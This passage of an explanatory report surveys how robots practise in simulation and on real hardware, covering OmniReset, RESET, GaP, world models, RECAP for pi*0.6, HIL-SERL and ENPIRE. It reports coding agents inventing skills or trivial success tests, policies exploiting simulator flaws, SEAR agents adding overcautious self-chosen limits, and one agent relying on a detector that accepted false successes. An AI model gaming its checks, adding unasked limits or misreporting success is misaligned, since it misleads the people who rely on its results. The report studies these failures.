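| Imitation of 100 real demonstrations, on the real robot | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Surprisingly, the camera policy did better with the real peg than with the simulated one. The scoring may explain much of this. On the real robot, the policy could drop the peg and try again, and an attempt counted as a failure only if a person had to step in. Only 9 of its 35 successes with the peg came on the first try. Recovering from a mistake is still a valuable skill, and practising from thousands of awkward positions prepares a policy well for it.

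The imitation policy succeeded once on each task. It had far less data than OmniReset's policy, so the comparison does not show that a simulated attempt is worth more than a real one. Simulated attempts are, however, much faster to collect. Recording all 80,000 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, whereas a robot that needed two minutes for each would take 111 days.

The drawer shows the clearest sim-to-real gap, with success falling from 84% in simulation to 15% in reality. Yin and colleagues explain that small errors in controlling the arm can ruin an attempt to flip it. The researchers also made the real tests easier by covering the table with a soft mat, fixing the peg hole and the tabletop in place, and putting a bracket behind the drawer's cabinet. They excluded attempts in which the robot pushed hard enough to dislodge these fixtures.

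A policy can also exploit a simulator's mistakes, much as a coding agent exploits a weak test. If the simulated gripper's joints are not rigidly linked, the gripper behaves like a spring, and a policy can learn to use bending that the real gripper doesn't allow. Yin and colleagues corrected this in the simulator. Some policies learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which needs precise timing and often fails on real hardware. To avoid such policies, the researchers trained several policies, added random errors to the policies' movements in simulation and kept the one that performed best. Results on this test predicted performance on the real robot well.

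### RESET: turning one demonstration into a practice task

OmniReset still needs someone to build the simulated scene. *RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds it from a single successful demonstration on a real robot. Suppose the robot puts an apple in a bowl while a camera records colour and depth. GPT-6 Astra models the objects from the first image, and MuJoCo simulates them together with the table and the robot. The demonstration's final state defines success, so the apple must be in the bowl, released and still. A person confirms this test once. It then stays fixed, and the robot's control program cannot access it.

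Basing the test on the demonstration closed a loophole in one task, which was to place a carton upright on a box. When the test required only that the carton be on the box, a program that knocked the carton flat scored 100%. The test based on the demonstration also required the carton to be upright, and the same program scored zero.

Before any practice, RESET checks the simulation by replaying the recorded movements in it. The simulated gripper has to pick up the apple by contact alone, as the real one did. If the simulated table is 2 centimetres too low, or the objects are 20% too big, the gripper fails to pick up the apple. A second check compares the objects' outlines with those in the recording. Neither check can detect a wrong mass or friction, so RESET can vary those properties during practice.

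A coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, then writes and revises the control program. The program runs steps such as locating the apple, grasping it and moving it to the bowl, and logs whether each one worked and, if not, why. In one failed attempt, the arm stopped with the apple beside the bowl. The agent read the log and replaced a single movement to a fixed height with a loop that tried lower and lower heights. The agent practises on 20 arrangements of the objects, and a revision replaces the current program only if it succeeds more often on 20 others. The final test uses 50 new arrangements.

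Across eight tasks, the finished programs succeeded in 97% of these simulated tests, compared with 27% for programs that the agent wrote without practice. Sun and colleagues also trained two kinds of neural policy on 100 successful runs of the finished program for each task, though 100 runs are very little data for the larger of the two models. These policies averaged 31% and 50%.

The agent needed between 100 and 320 simulated attempts per task. At two minutes each, 320 attempts would take a real robot almost 11 hours, with someone there to reset it.

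Detailed feedback accounted for most of the improvement. On two tasks, Sun and colleagues removed the logs and images, so that the agent saw only whether each attempt had succeeded. After eight rounds of revision, its programs succeeded in 12% of tests on the first task and none on the second. With full feedback, they reached 100% on the first task in three rounds and 98% on the second in five. Because the agent's weights were fixed, this is strong evidence that feedback during the work can improve a model's results with a robot, although two tasks is a small sample.

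Practice still worked with many errors in the simulated scene, but an error that hides a failure is dangerous. When the simulated table was 2 centimetres too low, the agent's first program for stacking cups happened to release them at the right height. It succeeded in 98% of practice attempts, so the agent had no reason to change it. The resulting program succeeded only 18 to 20% of the time in the correct simulation, compared with 96% for a program refined through practice there. The replay and outline checks flagged every lowered table and 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a working program.

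On real robots, the finished programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials without any changes. The robot that had given the demonstrations succeeded in 73 of 80. Three other robots practised in the same simulated scenes without demonstrations of their own. A two-armed Franka succeeded in 76 of 80 trials and an ARX LIFT2 in 61 of 80. A Unitree G1 humanoid succeeded in only 13 of 40, because its body shifts whenever its arms move and the simulation did not model this movement.

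Sun and colleagues also recreated real trials in simulation to see whether the outcomes matched. On the demonstrating robot, the outcomes matched in 95% of trials, only slightly better than the 91% that would have come from predicting success every time. On the LIFT2, they matched in 90% of trials, compared with 76% for always predicting success, so the simulation helped to predict which of that robot's attempts would fail.

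RESET does not yet handle cloth or throwing. It also can't simulate a task that no robot has completed, because it begins with a successful demonstration.

### Agents that write the simulation and the reward

Coding agents can also build a practice task without a demonstration. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, discusses an IEEE Spectrum article by Evan Ackerman on agents that set up simulations and write reward functions. If the task is to drop a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can create dozens of differently shaped boxes and rewrite the reward when the robot arm fails.

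The group behind the article's research also produced Graph-as-Policy, or *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for jobs such as packing groceries, where the robot and its workspace stay the same but the objects vary. One agent divides the job into parts, and others assemble each part from a library of 51 skills, such as recognising an object or planning a grasp. GaP runs the assembled program in simulation and revises it until a combined score for reliability and speed stops improving. The simulation is relatively easy to build because the user supplies 3D models of the objects and the range of their starting positions.

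An agent that writes both a program and its test can cheat. Chen, Xie and colleagues warn that coding agents sometimes invent skills that don't exist or choose a trivial measure of success. GaP reduces the incentive to cheat by separating writing a program from testing it.

A summary of *GaP* on the website Hugging Face reports that GaP succeeded 93 to 99% of the time, while vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, fell to about 20% when the objects' positions varied. GaP had the advantage of preparing for one known job, whereas those models are designed to do many.

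Agents can now simulate some soft objects too. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave OpenAI's Astra a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the wiping, including how the sponge deformed. A program that agents developed in this simulation then worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot knocked the rod over because the program's estimate of the rod's weight was wrong. The researchers gave the agent a video of the failure, and it corrected the simulation and the program.

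Ambi Robotics, which GaP co-author Ken Goldberg helped to found, uses the approach to analyse sorting data and update its robots. Tests suggest that the updates let each robot sort more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, or about 40 a day. Around 30% of the company's American fleet has the updates.

Larger scenes take longer to build. SceneSmith uses agents to create furnished rooms from text descriptions. A single room can take several hours, according to MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data*, and the developers have not yet added soft objects such as sponges.

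An imperfect simulation can still be useful for debugging. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested agent-written programs in simulated copies of real scenes. Some failures occurred because the software could not recognise an object or find a workable position for the arm. A simulator can reveal errors like these even if it models friction inaccurately.

Feedback from a simulator can also train the model that writes the programs. *CaP-X* reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, raised success rates in simulation and that the improvement carried over to real robots with little loss.

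### World models that predict the next image

A *world model* replaces hand-written physics with a neural network. *World Models* defines it as a network that takes an observation and an action and predicts the next observation. For a robot, the input could be a camera image and a command to close the gripper, and the output would be the next camera image. The network then bases its next prediction on that image, and repeating this produces a video of the whole attempt. Nobody has to measure the friction of a cup or model its shape, because the network learns from recordings how things usually move.

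The essay *learned sims* argues that robotics will eventually need learned simulators. Hand-built simulators would have to become more varied as robots move into more varied places, and the essay predicts that they will reach the same limits as hand-built computer vision did before deep learning. The investment firm a16z lists three uses for learned simulators in order of complexity: replaying a driverless car's error, generating extra training data, and reinforcement learning inside the model.

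Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a model that predicts images, because small errors add up and the policy can exploit them. At ten images a second, a 30-second task takes 300 predictions, each based on the one before. It is also less certain whether the robot has succeeded. A physics simulator stores the position of the cup, but the model produces only a picture of it, so something else has to judge from the picture whether the robot is holding the cup.

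A world model trained mainly on videos of successful grasps may show the cup rising with the gripper even when the fingers have closed beside it. A policy trained on these predictions is rewarded even when it misses the cup, so the training does not correct its aim.

Even random errors mislead a search for the best policy. If 1,000 policies all succeed 50% of the time, and a world model estimates their success rates with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the policy with the highest estimate will appear to succeed about 82% of the time, although it is no better than the others. Testing the most promising policies on a real robot would expose the mistake, and recordings of the tests could help correct the model. An engineer can directly repair a faulty gripper joint in a physics simulator, but a world model's errors are spread across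 its weights, so fixing them usually takes more training.

### Vedder's prediction and the case for real hardware

Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that conventional simulations built from real scenes will win. He expects robots to develop as language models did. Language models became more reliable once developers added reinforcement learning to imitation, because a model then scores badly if it makes a confident mistake and can't recover. Today's robot models have mostly learned by imitation and are still unreliable. People can correct the robots' mistakes and add the corrections to the training data, but Vedder thinks doing this for every new task would be unworkable. Instead, robots would learn the basics from recorded data and then practise in simulation.

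RESET supports part of this prediction, because it automates much of the work of turning a real scene into a simulation. Lorica points out in *I changed my mind about world models* (2026) that a major obstacle has been the labour of building a simulation with the properties that decide success or failure. Companies are investing in the same approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes the company's purchase of SceniX, which turns real robots and their surroundings into simulations for training and testing. But Vedder expects practice in simulation to make one general robot model reliable at thousands of tasks, and RESET does not show this, because it improves programs for particular tasks.

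The main argument for training on real hardware is that the physics is always right. O'Shei argues that a policy trained in an agent-written simulation adapts to the simulator's assumptions rather than to the friction, loose gears and sensor noise of a real machine. A real robot can also practise with wet cloth or a tangled cable without anyone simulating them.

Training in simulation can also rule out useful behaviour. Yin and colleagues halved the range of the simulated wrist joints, made the arm's movements smaller and rejected policies that were sensitive to small errors. These precautions helped their policies transfer to the real robot, but a robot that learns on hardware could keep any safe movement that works.

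Robots can also gather experience while they do paid work. Ambi Robotics still collects data as its machines sort parcels, although it calls the amount needed for universal picking "staggering". Other developers have built systems that practise on real robots. One is π\*0.6, a robot model that learns from its own attempts. Another is ENPIRE, in which Xiao and colleagues have coding agents run the experiments and compare simulation with reality on a block-pushing task called Push-T.

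Sun and colleagues object that this kind of practice takes hours or tens of hours per task, wears out the robot and needs special equipment to reset the scene. Real trials can still be worthwhile when each one corrects many simulated ones. In the sponge experiment, the agent needed only one video of the rod falling over to improve the simulation, and could then test its revised program without anyone standing the rod up again.

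## π*0.6: a robot model that learns from its own attempts

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence released π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model that improves by practising on real robots rather than in a simulator. In its training method, RECAP, people demonstrate a job, let the robot try it, correct some of its mistakes and record whether each attempt succeeded.

### Why copying is not enough

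Most robot models learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce the person's movements when the robot's cameras show similar images. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a post announcing the model of that name, explains that errors compound under this approach. Sooner or later the model makes a small mistake, such as closing the gripper in slightly the wrong place. The scene then looks a little different from the demonstrations, which makes a bigger mistake more likely.

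Suppose a task takes 200 seconds and the policy has a 1% chance each second of making a mistake that takes it outside the situations it was trained on. If it can never recover, it completes the task 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it recovers from nine out of ten such mistakes, it completes the task 82% of the time.

Imitation also limits speed. People move cautiously when they steer a robot remotely, as Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-100*, and the policy copies their pace. Recordings of the robot's own attempts show the mistakes it makes, but a policy trained only to copy those recordings would repeat the mistakes, so the training has to separate good movements from bad ones.

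### RECAP, step by step

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained π\*0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and types of robot. They then trained it on demonstrations of one target job, such as making espresso. The resulting policy succeeded some of the time.

The robot then attempts the job. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong. A person also labels each attempt as a success or a failure.

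A single label doesn't show which movement caused a failure. If the robot can't lock the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine, the mistake may have been picking it up at the wrong angle. GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. RECAP instead trains a second network, called a *value function*, to estimate from the camera images how well the attempt is going.

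The reward is −1 for every step the robot takes, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. For an attempt on course to succeed, the value *V* is therefore minus the number of steps still to go. RECAP judges a movement by how *V* changes over the next 50 steps:

*A* = *V*(50 steps later) − *V*(now) − 50.

Suppose that before the robot picks up the portafilter, the value function predicts that the task will take 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 after 50 steps, the advantage *A* is −2,900 + 3,000 − 50 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If a bad grip raises the prediction to 3,200 instead, the advantage is −250. The bad grip gets a low score immediately, even if the attempt fails much later.

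RECAP turns these scores into text. It labels roughly the best 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". For T-shirts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, only about the best 10% counted as positive. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then learns to reproduce all the movements, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. After training, the robot's software always supplies the positive label, so the policy produces movements like those labeled positive in the training data.

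The cycle can then repeat with the improved policy. Each round retrains the original pretrained model on all the data collected so far for the task, because continuing from the previous round's model could let errors build up. The conference version of *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a round took an average of 200 hours on one H100, a graphics processor used for AI.

### What practice added

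The number of attempts was small by the standards of language models.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 600 | 0 |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble boxes in a factory | 600 seconds | 1,200 | 720 |

That makes 4,100 attempts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million. Even if every attempt had used its full time limit, they would have taken only about 500 hours of robot time.

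Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with the same model trained only on demonstrations of each task. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Nearly all attempts with T-shirts and shorts already succeeded, but two rounds of practice raised successes per hour by 50%. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. Final success rates were above 90% on everything except varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

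π\*0.6 also made espresso for 13 hours straight, and Physical Intelligence reports that it folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Long runs like these don't require a perfect success rate. At 200 seconds per drink, 13 hours is enough for 234 attempts, and a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would fail at about 23 of them.

The practised policies had seen more data than the imitation baseline, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra data rather than the success labels. Two comparisons on T-shirts and shorts suggest that the extra data doesn't explain all of it. In the conference version, Amin and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's unaided attempts, and it did worse than the full method. They also trained two older reinforcement-learning methods on the same data as the full method.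 One of these, which comes close to imitating only the better parts of the data, produced a reasonably reliable but much slower policy. The way training uses the success labels therefore matters, as well as the amount of data.

RECAP can also correct a specific error. The policy trained on demonstrations often folded an orange T-shirt with its collar facing down. The researchers then counted a fold as successful only if the collar faced up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues describe this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned by itself.

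People still judged the attempts, stepped in when the robot went wrong and reset the scene, so RECAP automates neither the reset nor the reward, two of Karpathy's three requirements. Practice is feasible because demonstrations give the policy a good start, so it needs few attempts. The policy finds new ways of doing a task only through human corrections and small random variations in its movements. Much like R1-Zero, it mostly learns to do more often what it could already do sometimes.

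### Precise tasks in an hour or two

Smaller policies can learn short, precise tasks much faster. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) presents HIL-SERL, a system whose tasks include pushing a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys.

An operator first spends about five minutes steering the robot to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train a network to recognise success from camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck, which happens often at first and hardly at all by the end. The policy updates while practice continues, whereas RECAP collects a batch of attempts before retraining.

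Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the belt task took six. The policies then succeeded in every test, usually 100 per task. Policies trained by imitation had an average success rate of 49.7% and took an average of 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for the first group. On most tasks, the imitation policies received the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of human corrections. This comparison is stronger evidence for the value of rewards than the one between π\*0.6 and its baseline, because both groups received roughly equal human help.

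However, rewards alone were not enough. When Luo and colleagues removed human demonstrations and corrections on three tasks, the robot never succeeded at any of them, so it had no success to learn from. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 100% of the time at flipping an object in a pan, 48% at inserting the memory card and 0% at fitting a panel to a car dashboard.

RL-100, the system by Lei and colleagues, handles a wider range of movements, including folding towels, pouring and juicing oranges. It starts with imitation, improves the policy using recorded batches of its attempts, and finishes with a shorter period of live practice. Average success rose from 67.8% after imitation to 91.8% after the recorded batches and 100% after live practice. Across all the tasks, people gave 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots made about 7,000 attempts in about 85 hours.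 On every task but one, a person watched and pressed a key when the robot succeeded. On the other, pushing a T-shaped block into place, software calculated the reward from the block's position.

| System | Practice per task | Success after imitation | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks | 49.7% | 100% |
| RL-100 | About 12 hours on average | 67.8% | 100% |
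| π\*0.6 | 600 to 1,920 attempts | About twice as many failures on the hardest tasks | Over 90%, except varied laundry |

The table doesn't rank the systems, because their tasks are so different. HIL-SERL's tasks take seconds, while π\*0.6's take minutes and involve a chain of steps.

The perfect scores also don't rule out occasional failures. By the calculation used earlier for the plug, 100 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 97%. RL-100's main result is 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but that total combines two versions of the policy across eight tasks. Most combinations of version and task had 50 trials, which rule out only success rates below about 94%. The longest unbroken test was 250 towel folds. The juicing robot provided stronger evidence of reliability by serving customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

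### When a network judges success

HIL-SERL's success detector frees the operator from labelling every attempt. Luo and colleagues report that such detectors are generally more than 95% accurate. This figure must be read against the mix of training examples, typically 200 successes and 1,000 failures. If the test examples have the same mix, a detector that labels every attempt a failure is 83% accurate. One that is 95% accurate makes 60 mistakes in 1,200 attempts, so it could accept as many as 6% of failures or reject as many as 30% of successes.

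Suppose a detector accepts every success and 6% of failures, and judges each attempt once. If the robot succeeds 2% of the time, only a quarter of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If it succeeds half the time, 94% are. Demonstrations therefore make the rewards more reliable as well as improving the policy, because they raise the success rate before practice begins. A detector that checks every camera image has many more chances to accept a failure by mistake.

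Random mistakes by the detector mainly slow learning down, as Rad and colleagues showed for GRPO, but consistent ones are worse. A memory card resting just above its slot can look almost the same as a fully inserted one. If the detector always counts this as a success, the robot can learn to stop there. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples of such errors and add them to the detector's training data.

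A wrong label in RECAP affects the whole attempt, because the value function learns from the final result. One error among hundreds of attempts makes little difference. But if the people labelling the shirts had consistently overlooked the collar, the value function would have scored a collar-down fold as progress.

HIL-SERL needs a new detector for each task. In a blog post from the University of Southern California, Zhang and Anwar describe ReWiND, a model that scores progress from a video and a written instruction. It learns from five demonstrations for each of a small set of tasks and from part of a large public collection of robot recordings. A model trained only on successful videos has no examples of progress being lost, so it can't score failures properly. ReWiND therefore plays parts of the videos in reverse. A robot that has just picked up a cup appears to put it back, and the model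 learns to lower the score. After an hour of practice with these scores as rewards, robot policies improved fivefold. Reversed videos can't imitate every failure, such as a cup falling and breaking.

*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses general vision-language models to generate rewards while a robot practises, and reports that this corrected several different kinds of failure. Coding agents can also write success checks, as in ENPIRE. We can infer little from HIL-SERL's 95% figure about how often these more general methods make mistakes, because HIL-SERL's detectors only have to recognise one result from fixed cameras.

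### Faster practice in 2026

Physical Intelligence's later paper *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) introduces RL tokens (RLT), a way for a robot to practise only the hardest moments of a task. The large model stays fixed and passes a compact summary of what it perceives to a small network, which adjusts the movements the large model proposes. The small network can update hundreds of times a second. The robot can therefore use the large model to pick up an electric screwdriver and the small network to line it up with a 3-millimetre screw.

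The method made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster. In half of the final trials with an Ethernet cable, the robot was quicker than in any human demonstration. Training for this task took two hours but produced only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, so doubling the robot's speed would have saved less than eight minutes.

Other groups have tried to get more from each human correction. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct a movement and how consistent people are about each part of it. When inserting a plug, for example, people might correct its sideways position consistently but push it in at different speeds. The policy would then stay close to the human position but learn its own speed. With the same amount of practice data, BEE averaged 91.2% success across three real tasks and one simulated one, compared with 57.5%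 for RLT and 42.1% for another method, DSRL. It also needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks. But a person still has to be present. *ReF-HIL* (2026), another method from September, likewise begins with 20 demonstrations and relies on live corrections.

Robots have also improved without rewards, through more data and imitation alone. Physical Intelligence added data from Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, to the pretraining of π0.6, the model on which π\*0.6 is based. Missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%.

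### Does practice on one task help with another?

Practice will remain time-consuming if every job needs hundreds of its own attempts. RL-100 shows that a skill can carry over to variations of the same task. Without further training, its policies succeeded in about 90% of tests with changes such as pouring water instead of nuts or folding a towel of an unfamiliar shape. After one to three hours of extra practice, they reached 100% with a different towel material and with a new arrangement of bowling pins, but only 60% when pouring into a new container. Lei and colleagues leave transfer between different tasks to future work.

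RECAP's original policies don't test this kind of transfer either, because each practised a single task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) presented one general model trained partly on the experience those policies had collected. It folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes about as reliably as the separate π\*0.6 policies, and sometimes faster. One model can therefore learn from earlier practice on several tasks, and the robot doesn't have to repeat that practice for each new model.

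π0.7 also does things it never practised. It folded laundry on a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data contained no laundry folding with that robot. Its success rate matched that of expert operators using those arms for the task for the first time. With step-by-step spoken instructions, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which nobody had collected demonstrations. But π0.7 also learned from human videos, web data and demonstrations on many robots, so these results don't show that practice was what transferred.

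A direct test would train two copies of the model on the same demonstrations, let only one of them practise laundry and boxes, and then compare how well they make espresso. If the copy that had practised did better, developers could use the same practice to improve performance on many jobs. If it did no better, the robot would still need to practise each new job separately, with people to judge its attempts and clean up after them.

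## ENPIRE: coding agents that run experiments on real robots

While π\*0.6 practised, people judged its attempts and reset the scene. In June 2026, researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley released ENPIRE, in which software does both jobs. This lets coding agents experiment on robots much as Karpathy's autoresearch agent did on a computer. They change the training code, test the new policy on a robot and keep the change if the success rate rises.

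Xiao and colleagues built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, several cameras, one graphics processor and its own coding agent. The tasks include pushing pins into holes 4 millimetres across, seating a graphics processor in a motherboard and cutting a zip tie with scissors. In another task, Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.

### Building the test and the reset

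Before experiments begin, people and agents prepare each task together. They first set safety limits on where and how the arms may move. An attempt that breaks a limit counts as a failure and triggers a reset. The gripper also has a maximum force, so a robot that presses a pin against the edge of a hole stalls instead of damaging something.

To build the verifier, a person then records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast it must be. An agent writes a program to tell them apart, studies the program's mistakes and revises it. For the zip tie, the agent could examine the test examples but could not train on them or change how the score was calculated. Its program decides in under 150 milliseconds whether the strap has passed through the head, and it checks two camera views because a single view can be misleading. Repeatedly revising the program after studying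 the same test examples may still fit it to those examples, which could make the verifier less accurate on new attempts.

For pin insertion, the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the pin is fully in the hole and stays there, and 0 otherwise. It combines three signals. The cameras show whether the pin's tip lines up with the hole, the arm's joint angles show how far down the gripper has moved, and the motors' torque shows how much resistance the pin meets. Each signal can help detect failures that the others miss. A pin caught on the rim can look well aligned from above, but the gripper will be too high. A gripper that has dropped its pin will meet no resistance, even though it can reach the right depth.

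The agent also writes the reset program, using existing tools that recognise objects, track their positions and plan movements without collisions. For pin insertion, the program picks up a pin, turns it to a good angle and holds it over the hole. For the graphics processor, it pulls the part back out of its slot, using the gripper's torque to detect slipping. Every attempt therefore begins just before the hardest step. This saves robot time, but the policy learns only to insert the pin, not to pick it up.

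Xiao and colleagues freeze the verifier and the reset once people are satisfied with them. During the experiments, agents can use them but not edit them. This rules out the simplest kind of reward hacking, rewriting the test, but a policy can still exploit a flaw that the verifier already has.

### Running the experiments

In the pin experiments, each agent receives a task description, basic training code and the goal of 50 successes in a row. It can search the internet and run commands without asking permission. The agent reads research papers and the logs of earlier attempts, which include video and rewards, then decides what to try. It edits the training code, trains a policy and runs it on the robot, and the verifier scores each attempt.

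The agents share their work through Git, without a central coordinator. Each has its own branch of the code and can copy changes from the others. In one run, a team tried 86 ideas for inserting pins. Penalising the policy during reinforcement learning for straying too far from demonstrated movements helped most, raising the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into the training data added 3.8 points, and correcting for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3.

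Some of these gains may be noise. Xiao and colleagues' project page also lists a 12.5-point gain labelled "Re-evaluate". If this means they tested the same policy again, measurement error changed the score more than the best idea did. That would not be surprising with small samples. If a policy succeeds 85% of the time, two tests of 50 attempts each will differ by 10 points or more about one time in five.

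### What the agents achieved

Xiao and colleagues compared three agents on Push-T: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. For this task, the agents wrote control programs instead of training neural networks. All three solved it in simulation, where Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three agents failed on the real robot.

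Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to physics that varies from one trial to the next. In the simulator, a better program reliably gets a better score. On a real table, friction and the movement of the block vary, so scores can be misleading about whether a change improved the program. The variation also makes the task harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

More robots shortened the experiments, though by much less than a factor of eight.

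| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Total robot time, one robot | Total robot time, eight robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | Over 1.5 hours | 5.3 hours |

The last two columns include time when the robots stood idle while their agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to reply. Faster language models would therefore speed up these experiments even if the robots moved no faster. In larger teams, agents also spent more time reading one another's work, so each robot was active for a smaller share of the time. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then jumped with eight. The total tokens needed to reach a successful policy also rose steeply.

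An agent doesn't necessarily need to see the robot to improve it. On an easier version of Push-T, Codex took 55 minutes to reach its first success when it could look at images directly. Without images, it took 72 minutes, using numerical logs to work out much of what had happened. It took longest, 99 minutes, when it had to ask a separate model to describe the images.

Agents also improved an existing robot model by writing code around it. In simulation, one agent raised the success rate of GR00T, a vision-language-action model, by using ordinary motion planning to move the gripper above an object before grasping. The same approach then helped a real robot pick up scissors and cut a zip tie.

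### What the 99% success rate means

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks including Push-T, pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. They count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, a policy with only a 44% chance of success on each try would reach 99%, because 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99.

The robot can see where the pin ended up and adjust, so its tries are not independent and we can't calculate the first-try success rate from the 99% figure. Xiao and colleagues argue that a reliable robot needs, among other things, to recover from mistakes. That is fair for pins, which a robot can lift and try again, though every retry takes time. The argument is weaker for cutting, where a bad first try can damage something.

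The target of 50 successes in a row is also a weak test of 99% reliability. By the formula used earlier for the plug, meeting it would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is at most 5.8%, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The evidence is weaker still if the agents continue until they get 50 successes in a row. A policy that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50 runs of a single test, but if it keeps running, it will reach 50 successes in a row after 240 runs on average. A fresh test of the final policy would be much more informative if the number of runs were fixed in advance and first-try successes were reported separately.

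### When agents choose their own practice

The starting positions matter as much as the number of runs. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of ENPIRE, with newer language models and a similar pair of robot arms. Its agents had to learn to reset the scene as well as do the task, and they practised until they succeeded ten times in a row or had used up 12 hours. A person then arranged ten new scenes for the final test.

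Six practice runs reached ten successes in a row. Only one of the resulting programs, Claude Fable 5.1's for Push-T, succeeded in all ten test scenes, and two succeeded in only four. The agents' resets had rarely produced hard starting positions. When Claude Opus 5 practised Push-T, only 10 of 64 attempts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

ENPIRE's reset programs set up the scenes in which it tests policies, so its success rates could be too high for the same reason. However, Xiao and colleagues made the resets vary the scene, and they used a much wider range of positions for the graphics processor than earlier work had.

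The agents in SEAR also learned rules that were too cautious. Wang and colleagues found that in 87 of the 116 test runs that failed or only partly succeeded, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself, typically after one bad result during practice. Fable 5.1, for instance, concluded that the arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres, but tilting the gripper 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 0.56 metres.

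A verifier written by an agent can be worse than none. In one of SEAR's simulated experiments, Opus 5 had to build its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three were failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The detector later reported 699 successes, of which 91% were false. It also controlled when the robot stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent saved the detector's result as fact, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without the detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

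ENPIRE reduces this risk by having people supply the examples and assess the result. But a few minutes of recordings can easily miss a kind of failure that appears only after hundreds of attempts. Using a general-purpose model as the judge is not yet a safe alternative. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 such detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on the FailBench benchmark. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of successes and failures that a detector judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

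### How much work each new task needs

The human work has to be repeated for each new task, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as a one-time effort because all eight robots can use the same verifier and reset for every later experiment. Someone has to set the safety limits, record and label examples, and watch the reset program until it works reliably. The training system also mixes recordings of human-controlled attempts into each batch. If all this took one person a day, it would take far longer than the 40 minutes that eight robots spent learning to insert pins. The paper's acknowledgements also thank five people for operating the fleet.

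Some of what the agents learned on one task carried over to another. After the pin experiments, the agents wrote a summary of what had worked. New agents that received it, without any of the earlier data or trained policies, reached a high success rate on the graphics processor task. The summary helped them choose training methods, but the new task still needed its own verifier and reset, and an extra camera.

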